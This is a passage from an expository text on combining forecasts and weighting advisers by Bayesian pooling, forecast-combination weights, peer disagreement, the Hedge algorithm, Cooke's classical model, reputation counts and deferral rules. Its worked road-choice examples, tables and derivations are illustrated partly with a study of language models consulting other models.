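The agent must also avoid counting shared background knowledge twice. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) considers two calibrated reports of 80%, each from someone who started at 50% and saw independent evidence. Multiplying the odds gives 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%. But if both had started out knowing that the north road is open on 70% of days, each report would already include the prior odds of 7/3. The product would then count those odds twice, and dividing by them once gives 87%.

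### Errors that go together

The agent and the adviser may rely on the same map and so make some of the same mistakes. Throughout the table, the agent is right 55% of the time and the adviser 80%, but how often both are wrong on the same day varies.

| Days on which both are wrong | Credence in the adviser's road if they agree | Credence in the adviser's road if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 69% |
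| 9% (independent errors) | 83% | 77% |
| 11.7% | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 77% | 86% |
| 20% | 73% | 100% |

In the third row, the agent's forecast agrees with the adviser's on 58% of days whether or not the adviser is right, so it adds no information about whether the adviser is right. In the rows below, the agent should be more confident in the adviser's road when its own forecast disagrees than when it agrees, because agreement is now a sign that both have made the same mistake. In the last row, the agent is wrong whenever the adviser is, so if they disagree, the adviser must be right.

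The agent's forecast loses all its value with only slight dependence between its errors and the adviser's, when the share of days on which both are wrong rises from 9% to 11.7%. The adviser's road is still the better choice in every row, because the agent alone is wrong on more days than the adviser alone.

For numerical estimates, there is a formula for the weights. Let the agent and the adviser each estimate how long the drive will take. Neither is too high or too low on average. The standard deviations of their errors are $s$ for the agent and $a$ for the adviser, and $r$ is the correlation between the errors. If the adviser's estimate gets weight $w$ and the agent's gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

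$$w^2a^2+(1-w)^2s^2+2w(1-w)\,rsa.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for the adviser:

$$w=\frac{s^2-rsa}{s^2+a^2-2rsa}$$

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit this formula to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining forecasts. The next table compares the formula's result for $s=3$ and $a=1$ with a simple average of the two estimates.

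| Correlation | Adviser's weight | Agent's weight | Error size, best weights | Error size, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Above a correlation of 1/3, the agent should give its own estimate a negative weight. In the last row, the agent's error is always three times the adviser's and in the same direction, so the agent can work out the adviser's error from the gap between their estimates. If the drive takes 60 minutes and the adviser says 65, the agent says 75. The gap of 10 minutes is twice the adviser's error, so subtracting half of it from the adviser's estimate gives exactly 60.

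With a weaker correlation, the estimates may differ for two reasons. The adviser may have erred, in which case the combined estimate should move from the adviser's towards the agent's. Or both may have erred in the same direction, the agent by more, in which case it should move away from the agent's. The second effect is stronger when $rs$ is greater than $a$, that is, when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the adviser's error size to the agent's, which is 1/3 here.

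These weights are unstable when the two forecasters make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the adviser's weight is 1.375 when the agent's errors are 10% larger and −0.375 when the adviser's are 10% larger. A small mistake about who is more accurate can therefore change the sign of the adviser's weight. Winkler's 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence. People who combine forecasts usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often helps because it makes the estimated weights more stable, although zero is rarely the best cut-off.

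### Averaging the opinions

Averaging the credences is a simpler way to combine them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that each member of a group replace their credence with a weighted average of everyone's, and repeat this until they all agree. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner defended a similar procedure, in which the weights represent how much the members respect one another's judgement.

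On the roads, the agent's credence in north is 45% and the adviser's is 80%. Suppose the agent gives the adviser a weight of 0.7 and the adviser gives the agent 0.1. Their credences are 69.5% and 76.5% after one round, 74.4% and 75.8% after two, and eventually converge on 75.6%. Neither learns anything new about the roads between rounds, so the result depends entirely on their initial credences and the weights. The procedure doesn't include a way to choose those weights.

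In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) have each expert give more weight to opinions closer to their own, and prove that the experts then reach a consensus. They also show that rational experts prefer opinions similar to their own if their opinions are scored with a quadratic rule such as Brier's. This weighting seems a poor policy for an agent that doubts its own forecasts, because it gives the most weight to whoever shares the agent's mistakes.

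The next table compares averaging with the Bayesian answer on the roads, again with independent errors.

| Method | Credence in the adviser's road if they agree | If they disagree | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast alone | 55% | 45% | 0.2475 |
| Adviser's forecast alone | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Equal average | 67.5% | 62.5% | 0.181 |
| Multiplying the odds | 83% | 77% | 0.159 |

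The main difference is in the first column of credences, where the agent agrees with the adviser. The Bayesian answer there is 83%, but no average of 55% and 80% can exceed 80%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence when a weaker source independently supports the same answer. Unequal weights, with about 0.9 on the adviser, can match the Bayesian 77% when the two disagree, but they can't fix the agreement case.

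Averaging the two reports and multiplying their odds lead to the same choice of road. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two reports, one method gives an answer above 50% exactly when the other does. A test that counts only correct choices would therefore not show the difference between the methods, but the difference can affect a bet. At a price of 0.70, the agent should buy a ticket on the adviser's road, but it would decline if it relied on the average. With more than two reports, even the choice can differ. One report of 99% and three of 30% average 47%, while multiplying their odds gives 89%.

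Averaging can still be correct. In another of Tammet and colleagues' examples, a claim about "Cambridge" is equally likely to refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. It has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to one and an 80% chance if it refers to the other. The right answer is the average, 55%, because only one of the two figures applies. Averaging is also right when two reports of 80% restate the same evidence.

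As a general rule, however, averaging has a drawback. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that averaging first and then updating on new data gives a different result from updating first and then averaging. Suppose the agent and the adviser both get a bulletin that is three times as likely if north is open as if it is closed. Averaging their credences first leads to 83.3%, and updating first leads to 81.7%. A geometric average (averaging the log-odds) avoids this problem, but the probability it gives to "A or B" can differ from the sum of those it gives to A and to B, even when A and B can't both be true. No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians reply that a group's pooled opinion needn't behave like one person's. That may be a good enough answer for a committee, but an agent that adopts the average as its own credence has to act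 on it and update it as new data arrives.

Averaging has nevertheless done well in practice. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports that the average of several people's probability estimates is generally better than the individual estimates. The road example fits this if "better" means better than a typical individual estimate, since the average's score of 0.181 beats the mean of the two individual scores, 0.204. The average still scores worse than the adviser. Clemen (1989) reviewed research on combining forecasts and found that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), the theoretically optimal weights of Bates and Granger perform poorly on real data, and economists call the repeated success of simpler methods the "forecast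 combination puzzle".

The fragility of those weights explains at least part of the puzzle. An equal average doesn't require estimating weights, so it avoids the errors that come from estimating them on a short record. But Radchenko and colleagues improved on equal weights by using a better cut-off for small and negative weights. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the improvement was more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Equal weights are also most attractive when the forecasters are about equally good, so they are less attractive for combining an agent at 55% with an adviser at 80%.

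### Equal weight for peers

Philosophers have debated averaging mainly for *epistemic peers*, who have roughly the same information and ability. On the *equal weight view*, someone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. David Christensen, who defends moving toward a peer's opinion, uses the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and each calculate the share. One gets $43 and the other $45. If both are equally good at arithmetic, neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, and each should become much less confident in their own answer.

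The Bayesian calculation gives the same answer about who is likely to be right. If two independent, equally accurate forecasters name different roads, each is 50% likely to be right. But it doesn't follow that peers should average their credences. Suppose two peers are each 80% sure of north after reading the same bulletin. If the bulletin is wrong 20% of the time and both have read it correctly, they should stay at 80%. If the bulletin is always right but each misreads it 20% of the time, independently, they should move to 94%, whereas averaging would still give 80%.

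Averaging can also make two claims dependent when both peers consider them independent. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) list conditions that an equal weight rule might have to meet, and one is that it should preserve judgements of independence that both peers share. Suppose one peer gives each of two claims a probability of 20%, the other gives each 80%, and both regard the claims as independent. The averages are 50% for each claim and 34% for both together (the average of 4% and 64%), but independence would require 25%.

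Defenders of the *steadfast view* reply that a person may sometimes keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. One argument is that the shared evidence is what matters. If one friend has added up the bill correctly, the bill still supports that answer after the other friend gets it wrong. Another is that the same evidence may permit more than one reasonable credence, so disagreement needn't show that anyone has made a mistake. Critics also argue that a general policy of moving toward a peer's opinion undermines itself, because most philosophers reject the policy and its defenders would then have to move toward rejecting it too.

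These replies don't much help an agent with a poor record. It may be entitled to keep its view when it has reasoned well, but it has reached the wrong answer on 45% of days and needs a policy that covers those days too. Permitting different credences doesn't help much either, because only one road is open and the adviser names it more often than the agent does. The self-undermining objection applies to a general rule about disagreement, and an agent can weight advice about roads by skill at predicting which road is open without accepting that rule.

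The steadfast side is right, though, that equal weight shouldn't be automatic. If a friend says one person's share is $450 and the whole bill was less than that, the answer itself is evidence of a mistake. The likelihood ratio accounts for this, because a friend who is calculating properly would almost never give that answer.

### The model of the adviser

The Bayesian approach requires the agent to model the adviser, and Lindley and colleagues regard the difficulty of doing so as the main practical obstacle to their method. Valsecchi points out that there may be no record of the expert's past predictions. He also describes a problem raised by Simon French, the "yes-man" who merely repeats the agent's opinion. This adviser provides no new evidence, but an agent that doesn't realise this will become more confident on hearing its own view again.

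Morris tried to avoid much of the modelling. *Combining Expert Judgments* proves, from a set of assumptions, that the agent should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by its own and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the road example, the products are 0.80 × 0.45 for north and 0.20 × 0.55 for south, which again gives north a 77% probability. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule leaves no room for dependence between the two opinions, and that calibrating the expert properly brings back the modelling Morris wanted to avoid. The objection seems correct. If both forecasters are wrong together on 15% of days, the answer should be 86%, but the rule still gives 77%.

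An agent can also get by with a partial model. Valsecchi describes a result by Genest and Schervish for an agent that is willing to specify only some features of how the expert's probability relates to the event. If the formula has to work whatever the rest of the model looks like, the new credence must be a linear function of the expert's probability. And since the agent can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average, the function has the form

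$$\text{new credence}=\text{old credence}+\lambda\,(\text{report}-\text{expected report}).$$

The agent's update depends on how far the report differs from what the agent expected to hear. Averaging instead uses the difference between the report and the agent's own credence, which is equivalent only if the agent expects the adviser to agree with it on average. In the roads example, after forecasting south, the agent expects the adviser's credence in north to average 48.2%, and $\lambda$ is about 0.99. When the adviser says 80%, the agent adds almost all of the 31.8-point difference to its own 45% and again arrives at 77%.

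For some decisions the agent needs to know even less. With one forecast from the adviser, the likelihood ratio is the same, 4, whether the agent is sure that the adviser is right 80% of the time or thinks that 65% and 95% are equally likely. If the agent only has to choose a road, and both roads are equally likely to be right at the start and both mistakes are equally bad, it needs to know that the adviser is right more often than the agent is, but not the exact percentages or the correlation.

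Errors in estimating an adviser's reliability matter for bets and numerical estimates. Suppose the agent believes the adviser is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. When they disagree, the agent gives the adviser's road a 77% chance of being right, but the correct figure is 55% if their errors are independent. The agent still takes the better road, but if it buys a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if that road is right, it loses 0.15 on average.

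Bayes' theorem also doesn't protect an agent that is wrong about whether it or its adviser predicts better. Lindley and colleagues raise a version of this problem. In their method, a perfectly coherent investigator helps correct a fallible person's probabilities, and the two may be the same person. If the investigator is fallible too, someone has to correct the investigator, and the regress stops only when it reaches someone coherent. They think it is reasonable to expect people to find and remove their own inconsistencies when they are more reflective, perhaps with pencil and paper. Such reflection can make the agent's opinions about the adviser consistent, but the agent needs outside information, such as a record of the adviser's past forecasts, to learn how often the adviser is right.

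## Setting weights by track record

One view is that an agent should weight an adviser's guidance by how accurate the adviser has been in the past. The agent can do this by counting the adviser's mistakes, without knowing how the adviser makes its forecasts.

### The Hedge algorithm

Machine learning researchers call this approach *prediction with expert advice*. An "expert" is anything that makes a forecast, however bad, so the agent can include itself as one. The best-known method is *Hedge*, also called exponential weights, which *Online Learning* (2018) describes as a generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's *weighted majority* algorithm. With $N$ experts, it works as follows.

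1. Give every expert a weight of 1, or start an expert higher if there is reason to expect it to do well.
2. Each day, divide each weight by the total to get a probability, and use these probabilities to pick one expert at random to follow.
3. When the result is known, give each expert a loss between 0 and 1. On the roads, naming the closed road costs 1 and naming the open road costs 0.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a positive number called the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

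For two experts and 1,000 days, a good learning rate is about 0.074, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. The table assumes that the agent is wrong on 45% of days and the adviser on 20%, with errors spread evenly.

| Days so far | Agent's errors | Adviser's errors | Chance of following the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 9 | 4 | 59% |
| 40 | 18 | 8 | 68% |
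| 100 | 45 | 20 | 87% |
| 200 | 90 | 40 | 98% |

Freund and Schapire proved a limit on what this learning costs, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) restates. Over $T$ days, the expected loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With $N=2$ and $T=1{,}000$, this is about 19 errors. The adviser makes 200, so an agent that uses Hedge can expect to make at most 219, compared with 450 on its own. If the errors are spread as in the table, the excess is about 9.

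The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at $N$. Let $L$ be the agent's expected total loss and $L^*$ that of the best expert. At the end, the total weight is at least the best expert's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Each day the total shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta m+\eta^2/8}$, where $m$ is the agent's expected loss that day. (This step uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.) Putting the two together gives

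$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Raising the learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives the bound above. With a cruder inequality, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gets a bound twice as large. The agent needs to know $T$ in advance to set this rate. Lowering the rate as the days pass avoids this, but the guarantee in *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) is then $4\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or about 105 errors.

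The proof holds even if the adviser is dishonest, poorly calibrated or not independent of the agent, but it does require the random choice in step 2. Suppose two experts always disagree, and an opponent can predict which one the agent will follow. Each day, the opponent closes the road that expert names. The agent is then wrong on all 1,000 days, although one of the experts is wrong on at most 500. If the opponent knows the weights but not the random draw, the agent can expect at most 519 errors.

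The guarantee is only relative to the best single expert, so if every expert is poor, the agent will be too. But the agent can improve the list by adding experts, since the bound grows only with the logarithm of $N$. With 100 experts, the bound is still only 48 errors. The agent could add "the opposite of what the adviser says", in case the adviser is right only 20% of the time. It could also add the Bayesian combination of the two forecasts and weight it by its track record like any other expert.

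The extra loss is much smaller if the agent takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities and measures loss by the Brier score. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1/2, a standard bound in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) limits the extra loss to $\ln N/\eta$ for $N$ experts. For two experts, that is a total of 1.4 over any number of days. The extra loss is smaller because the Brier score squares errors, so the average of two different forecasts has a lower loss than the average of their losses.

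Bayesian updating is a special case of Hedge. If an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the learning rate is 1, step 4 multiplies the expert's weight by that probability. This is Bayes' theorem, with each hypothesis being that a particular expert's probabilities are right.

### Experts who speak only on some days

Some advisers know about only one kind of case and should keep quiet about the rest, like a truck driver who comments only after snow. It would be unfair to count her silence as a mistake, but counting it as a success would reward her for never speaking.

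*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* solves this by assigning a silent expert the same loss as the combined forecast. Suppose the adviser has a weight of 0.5, the agent 0.3 and the driver 0.2. On a dry day, the adviser gives north an 80% chance of being open, the agent gives it 45% and the driver says nothing. The weighted average of the two forecasts is 67%. If north is open, the adviser's loss is 0.04, the agent's is 0.30 and the driver's is 0.11, as if she had also said 67%. Her weight relative to the combined forecast therefore changes only on days when she speaks. Over those days, the combined forecast's total Brier score can be at most 2.2 worse than hers.

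In a more general version, each expert states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its forecast, and its gains and losses count in proportion to that confidence. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) extends its guarantees to this version, treating zero confidence as silence. It also treats a new expert as one that was silent on all earlier days, so the agent can add experts as it meets them.

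This is a way to trust an adviser on only some questions when weights are set by track record. The agent can also apply it to itself by entering its own forecast only on days when it has seen the junction.

### Questions with known answers

Experts often advise on events that nobody will observe for years, such as a volcanic eruption, so the agent can't wait for a track record to build up. Roger Cooke's *classical model* solves this by testing the experts first. An analyst asks them about quantities in their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three figures, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third.

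The model then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that these two scores combine into the expert's weight. The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one did. The informativeness score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. In the usual version, the weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

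Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. If an expert is calibrated, the true value should fall below their 5% figure about once, in each of the two middle ranges about nine times, and above their 95% figure about once. The first expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 and the score is 0.006. Even if the second expert is twice as informative, the first gets about fifty times the weight. The model thus penalizes poor performance much more than Hedge would after 20 questions, and it penalizes overconfidence in particular.

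*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews thirty-three applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. In a few studies the experts also rated one another, and their ratings were negatively correlated with measured performance, which supports testing experts rather than asking them to rate each other.

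Part of this advantage could come from testing the weights on the same questions that set them. The true values of the quantities of interest usually aren't known in time to test the weights, so analysts set the weights on some of the test questions and compare the combinations on the rest. Clemen's 2008 criticism of performance weights is the most thorough, but it used a small sample of studies, and later comparisons on held-out questions have favoured performance weights.

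This is compatible with the success of equal weights in economic forecasting, because the experts in Cooke's studies differed widely in skill. The model's main practical weakness is the work it requires. Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding, and the test questions have to come from the experts' own field, because their performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance in that field.

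### Keeping a count and its uncertainty

An adviser who has been right 4 times out of 5 and one who has been right 80 times out of 100 have the same success rate, but the agent knows much more about the second. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for electronic commerce that takes this into account. The agent counts the adviser's good advice, $\alpha$, and bad advice, $\beta$. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the resulting estimate of reliability as

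$$\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+2}.$$

Dawid's agent used this formula for a coin of unknown bias, so the formula assumes that the adviser's chance of being right never changes.

*Subjective logic* splits the same record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) sets them to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and 2, each divided by $\alpha+\beta+2$.

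| Good advice | Bad advice | Estimated reliability | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The Bayesian calculation can use the estimate as the adviser's reliability. After 20 days, the adviser's log-odds weight would be 1.22, a little below the 1.39 that a known reliability of 80% would justify.

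Records can also come from other people. If two people watched the adviser on different days, the agent adds their counts. If they watched on the same days, adding the counts would use the same evidence twice.

An agent that doesn't fully trust the person reporting a record should give the report less weight. The usual rule in subjective logic multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by the agent's belief in the reporter, and moves the remainder to uncertainty. Škorić and colleagues object that this rule doesn't correspond to any sensible treatment of evidence. Suppose the agent's opinion of a friend rests on 4 good reports and 1 bad one, and the friend describes an adviser with 80 successes and 20 failures. After discounting, those 100 observations count for only about 2.5. However many observations the friend reported, they would count for less than 2.7. But if the friend reports the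 same 100 observations in two halves, they count for nearly 5, so the result depends on how the friend divides the record.

The proposed replacement discounts the observation counts themselves. If the agent multiplies them by its 0.57 belief in the friend, 100 observations become 57, whether they arrive all at once or in two halves.

### When to consult at all

The methods so far assume that advice is free and that hearing it does no harm. If asking has a cost $c$, the *learning-to-defer* rule is to pass a case $x$ to the adviser when

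$$E[\text{agent's loss}\mid x]\;>\;E[\text{adviser's loss}\mid x]+c.$$

The agent estimates both losses from past cases like $x$. In the table, a mistake costs 1 and asking costs 0.05.

| Kind of day | Agent's error rate | Adviser's error rate | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 8% | −0.03 |
| Fog | 50% | 48% | −0.03 |
| Roadworks | 30% | 5% | +0.20 |

The agent is least certain in fog, but the adviser can't see through fog either. The agent should ask on days with roadworks, even though it is more confident then. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that carry out long tasks. It argues that what matters at each step is whether an intervention would change the outcome, which the probability of failure doesn't settle. It also reports that these agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict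 success better than the number of steps taken alone. This is a reason to estimate the losses from results.

Advice can also mislead an agent that would have been right alone. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, include this risk in a rule for a language model that can consult other models. Their rule uses four quantities:

- $\kappa$ is the agent's chance of being right on its own.
- $\rho$ is its chance of being right after consulting, if trustworthy advice is available.
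- $\delta$ is how much its accuracy falls below $\kappa$ if it consults and the advice is unreliable.
- $T$ is its trust, which is the estimated reliability of the best adviser on this question.

(This $T$ is not the number of days.) The expected accuracy of consulting is an average of the good and bad cases:

$$A(T)=T\rho+(1-T)(\kappa-\delta).$$

The agent should consult if $A(T)\ge\kappa$. Subtracting $\kappa$ from both sides gives

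$$T(\rho-\kappa)\ge(1-T)\,\delta,$$

so the expected gain from good advice must be at least as large as the expected harm from bad advice. If $\rho>\kappa$ and $\delta>0$, solving for $T$ gives the break-even trust level:

$$T^*=\frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta-\kappa}.$$

Suppose the agent on the roads is right 55% of the time alone and 90% of the time with trustworthy advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 15 points. Then $T^*=0.15/0.50=0.30$. Consulting gives an accuracy of 80% if its trust is 0.8 but only 50% if its trust is 0.2, so in the second case it should rely on itself. An agent that is right 80% of the time alone would need a trust of 0.60. The rule doesn't include a penalty for asking, but one could be added to the numerator as $c$. A penalty of 0.05 raises the first agent's threshold to 0.40.

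BaRe-Mem learns all four quantities from answers that someone has checked. It uses a regression that accounts for the kind of question, so the same adviser's estimated reliability can rise for science questions and fall for logic questions. Before any answers have been checked, every adviser's estimated reliability is 1/2.

Feng and colleagues tested six central models, each with the same six advisers, on nine sets of questions. They replaced a growing share of the advice with fluent but wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder tasks for one central model, Qwen3-14B.

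| Method | No advice replaced | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Majority vote of the advisers | 64.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Always consult | 69.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Always consult, weighting advisers by record | 75.6 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| *Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem consults* | *90%* | *83%* | *76%* | *61%* | *21%* |

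With honest advice, nearly all of the improvement over ordinary consultation comes from weighting the advisers. The option not to consult becomes valuable when most of the advice is bad, because weighting only ranks the advisers, and consulting even the best one may be worse than consulting no one. On the easier tasks, BaRe-Mem still consulted about 85% of the time when all the advice had been replaced. This did little harm, since the model scored 73.2% when it always consulted and 72.9% alone.

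A separate experiment compared BaRe-Mem with a plain count of successes. A lead model assigned parts of a task to other models and tried another model whenever a checker rejected the result. Across the six lead models, BaRe-Mem raised the task completion rate by 9.1 to 11.4 percentage points over the lead model's own choices, but by only 1.8 to 4.9 points over the count. Counting alone therefore improved the completion rate by at least 4 points for every lead model.

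BaRe-Mem's estimates are not well calibrated. When all the advice was wrong, it still estimated the advisers' reliability at around 0.2. Such errors don't always change the agent's decision, because it only needs to know whether consulting beats answering alone. In the road example, 0.2 and 0 are both below the threshold of 0.30, so they lead to the same decision.

### Little feedback

Small differences in reliability take a long time to detect. If the agent is right 55% of the time and the adviser 80%, Hedge's guarantee is better than the agent's own record after 6 days. If the adviser is right only 57% of the time, the guarantee takes nearly 900 days to become better, although the agent then loses little by choosing the wrong source.

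Feedback can also be incomplete. A single trip shows the agent how both forecasts did, because exactly one road is open, but a diner who picks one of ten restaurants learns nothing about the other nine or the critics who recommended them. EXP4, a version of Hedge for such cases, estimates the missing losses from the choices made. According to *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024), its extra loss grows as $\sqrt{TK\ln M}$ for $M$ experts and $K$ possible actions. The extra loss is therefore about three times as large with ten actions as with one, ignoring constants. If the agent can also decline to act, at no gain or loss, *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees that can be significantly stronger than EXP4's.

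Checking a small share of outcomes can be enough to help. In the BaRe-Mem experiments, accuracy clearly improved even when the memory received fewer than 1% of the outcomes, about 170. If no outcomes ever become known, the agent needs another way to judge reliability, which is a separate problem.

### Advisers who change

Suppose the adviser is wrong on 20% of days for 500 days, then loses its source at the roads department and is wrong on 80% of days for the next 500. The agent's own predictions are wrong on 45% of days throughout. By day 500, the adviser has made 125 fewer errors than the agent would have made alone, and that lead takes another 357 days to disappear. Until shortly before it does, Hedge almost always follows the adviser. Hedge makes about 459 errors over the 1,000 days, close enough to the 450 the agent would have made alone to be within its guarantee. An agent that switched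 from the adviser to its own predictions after day 500 would have made only 325.

BaRe-Mem has a similar weakness. Its estimates don't depend on the order of the checked results, so when an adviser gets worse, the adviser's old successes still offset its recent failures. Feng and colleagues prove this property and present it as a strength, which it is when an adviser's reliability is fixed. Their experiments keep the share of misleading advice fixed during each run, so they don't test what happens when an adviser gets worse.

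One remedy is to give older results less weight, but the agent then has to decide how quickly the weight should fall. Another uses the method for experts who are sometimes silent. Each day the agent adds a new copy of its own forecast and of the adviser's, and treats each copy as silent on all earlier days. The copy of its own forecast added on day 501 therefore doesn't have to overcome the adviser's 125-error lead. This makes 2,000 experts over 1,000 days, but the bound on the extra error grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Over the last 500 days, the combined forecast's total Brier score can be at most about 15 worse than the day-501 copy's.

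### Records built in order to exploit them

An adviser may also be honest for 500 days so that the agent will believe it when it lies on day 501. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) shows how such trust can harm a learner that relies on a model of the expert. In its simulations, an expert who chose at random among the wrong actions was at worst useless, but an adversarial expert could leave the learner worse off than with no information, because the learner came to believe it was in a different world.

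Hedge offers more protection because the agent's own forecast is among those it weights. Whatever the adviser does, the agent can expect to make at most 19 more errors over 1,000 days than it would have made alone. An adviser that starts out honest and later turns deceitful can therefore undo the benefit of its earlier honesty, but can do little harm beyond that.

However, this protection depends on the stakes being similar from day to day. Suppose that a mistake costs $1 on each of the first 999 days and $1,000 on the last. Hedge needs losses between 0 and 1, so a loss of 1 has to stand for $1,000. The guarantee of 19 errors then becomes $19,000, which is worthless because the agent could never lose more than $1,999 in total. The adviser can be honest about every small decision and lie about the large one. A track record can't rule this out unless it includes decisions with comparable stakes.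 Without them, the adviser's motives matter as much as its past accuracy.

Online markets face the same problem with sellers. Fan, Tan and Whinston find that popular feedback systems don't give sellers a sustained incentive to be honest. They propose *exponential smoothing*, which gives recent transactions more weight. In their simulations, this sustained the incentive. After 500 good transactions and one bad one, the beta formula still gives a seller a score of 0.996. With smoothing, if each new transaction counts for 10% of the score, one bad transaction lowers a perfect score to 0.90. But smoothing makes the score noisier and lets a dishonest seller regain a good score sooner.

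An adviser can escape a penalty by returning under another name. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* notes that pseudonyms and frequent changes of account make penalties difficult to enforce. Under the beta formula, a newcomer starts at 0.50, so any adviser whose score has fallen below that gains by starting again. The agent can reduce this incentive by giving strangers a lower starting score, but it will then take longer to benefit from honest newcomers.

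## Learning from what others choose

An agent can also learn from people who make no forecasts, by treating their choices as evidence of what they believe and want.

### The noisy-choice model

To apply Bayes' theorem to a choice, the agent needs to know how likely the chooser was to make it. The usual model assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

$$P(o)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\lambda U(o')}}$$

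Here $U(o)$ is the option's expected utility by the chooser's own credences and tastes. The *rationality coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how reliably the chooser picks the option with the highest $U(o)$. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives the example of three options worth 5, 4 and 3. If $\lambda$ is 0, the chooser picks each a third of the time. If $\lambda$ is 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and if it is 5, the chooser picks the best option more than 99% of the time.

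With only two options, the log-odds of picking the better one are $\lambda$ times the difference in utility. Suppose a driver's utility is 1 higher on the open road than on the closed one. If her $\lambda$ is 1.39, she picks the open road 80% of the time, and 1.39 is also the log-odds weight of an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the difference in utility doubles, she picks the open road 94% of the time. In this model, mistakes are therefore rarer when more is at stake, which is plausible for slips of attention but less so for mistakes caused by panic.

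### Belief or taste?

A choice depends on the chooser's credences, tastes and rationality coefficient all at once, so a single choice can't reveal any of them. Take someone who carries an umbrella. Let $q$ be her credence in rain, $L$ the utility she loses by getting wet, and $c$ the utility she loses by carrying the umbrella. Leaving it at home costs her $qL$ on average and taking it costs $c$, so the log-odds that she takes it are

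$$\lambda\,(qL-c).$$

Each person in the table takes an umbrella with the same probability, 73%.

| Person | Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Cost of carrying | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks rain fairly likely | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Hates getting wet | 0.2 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
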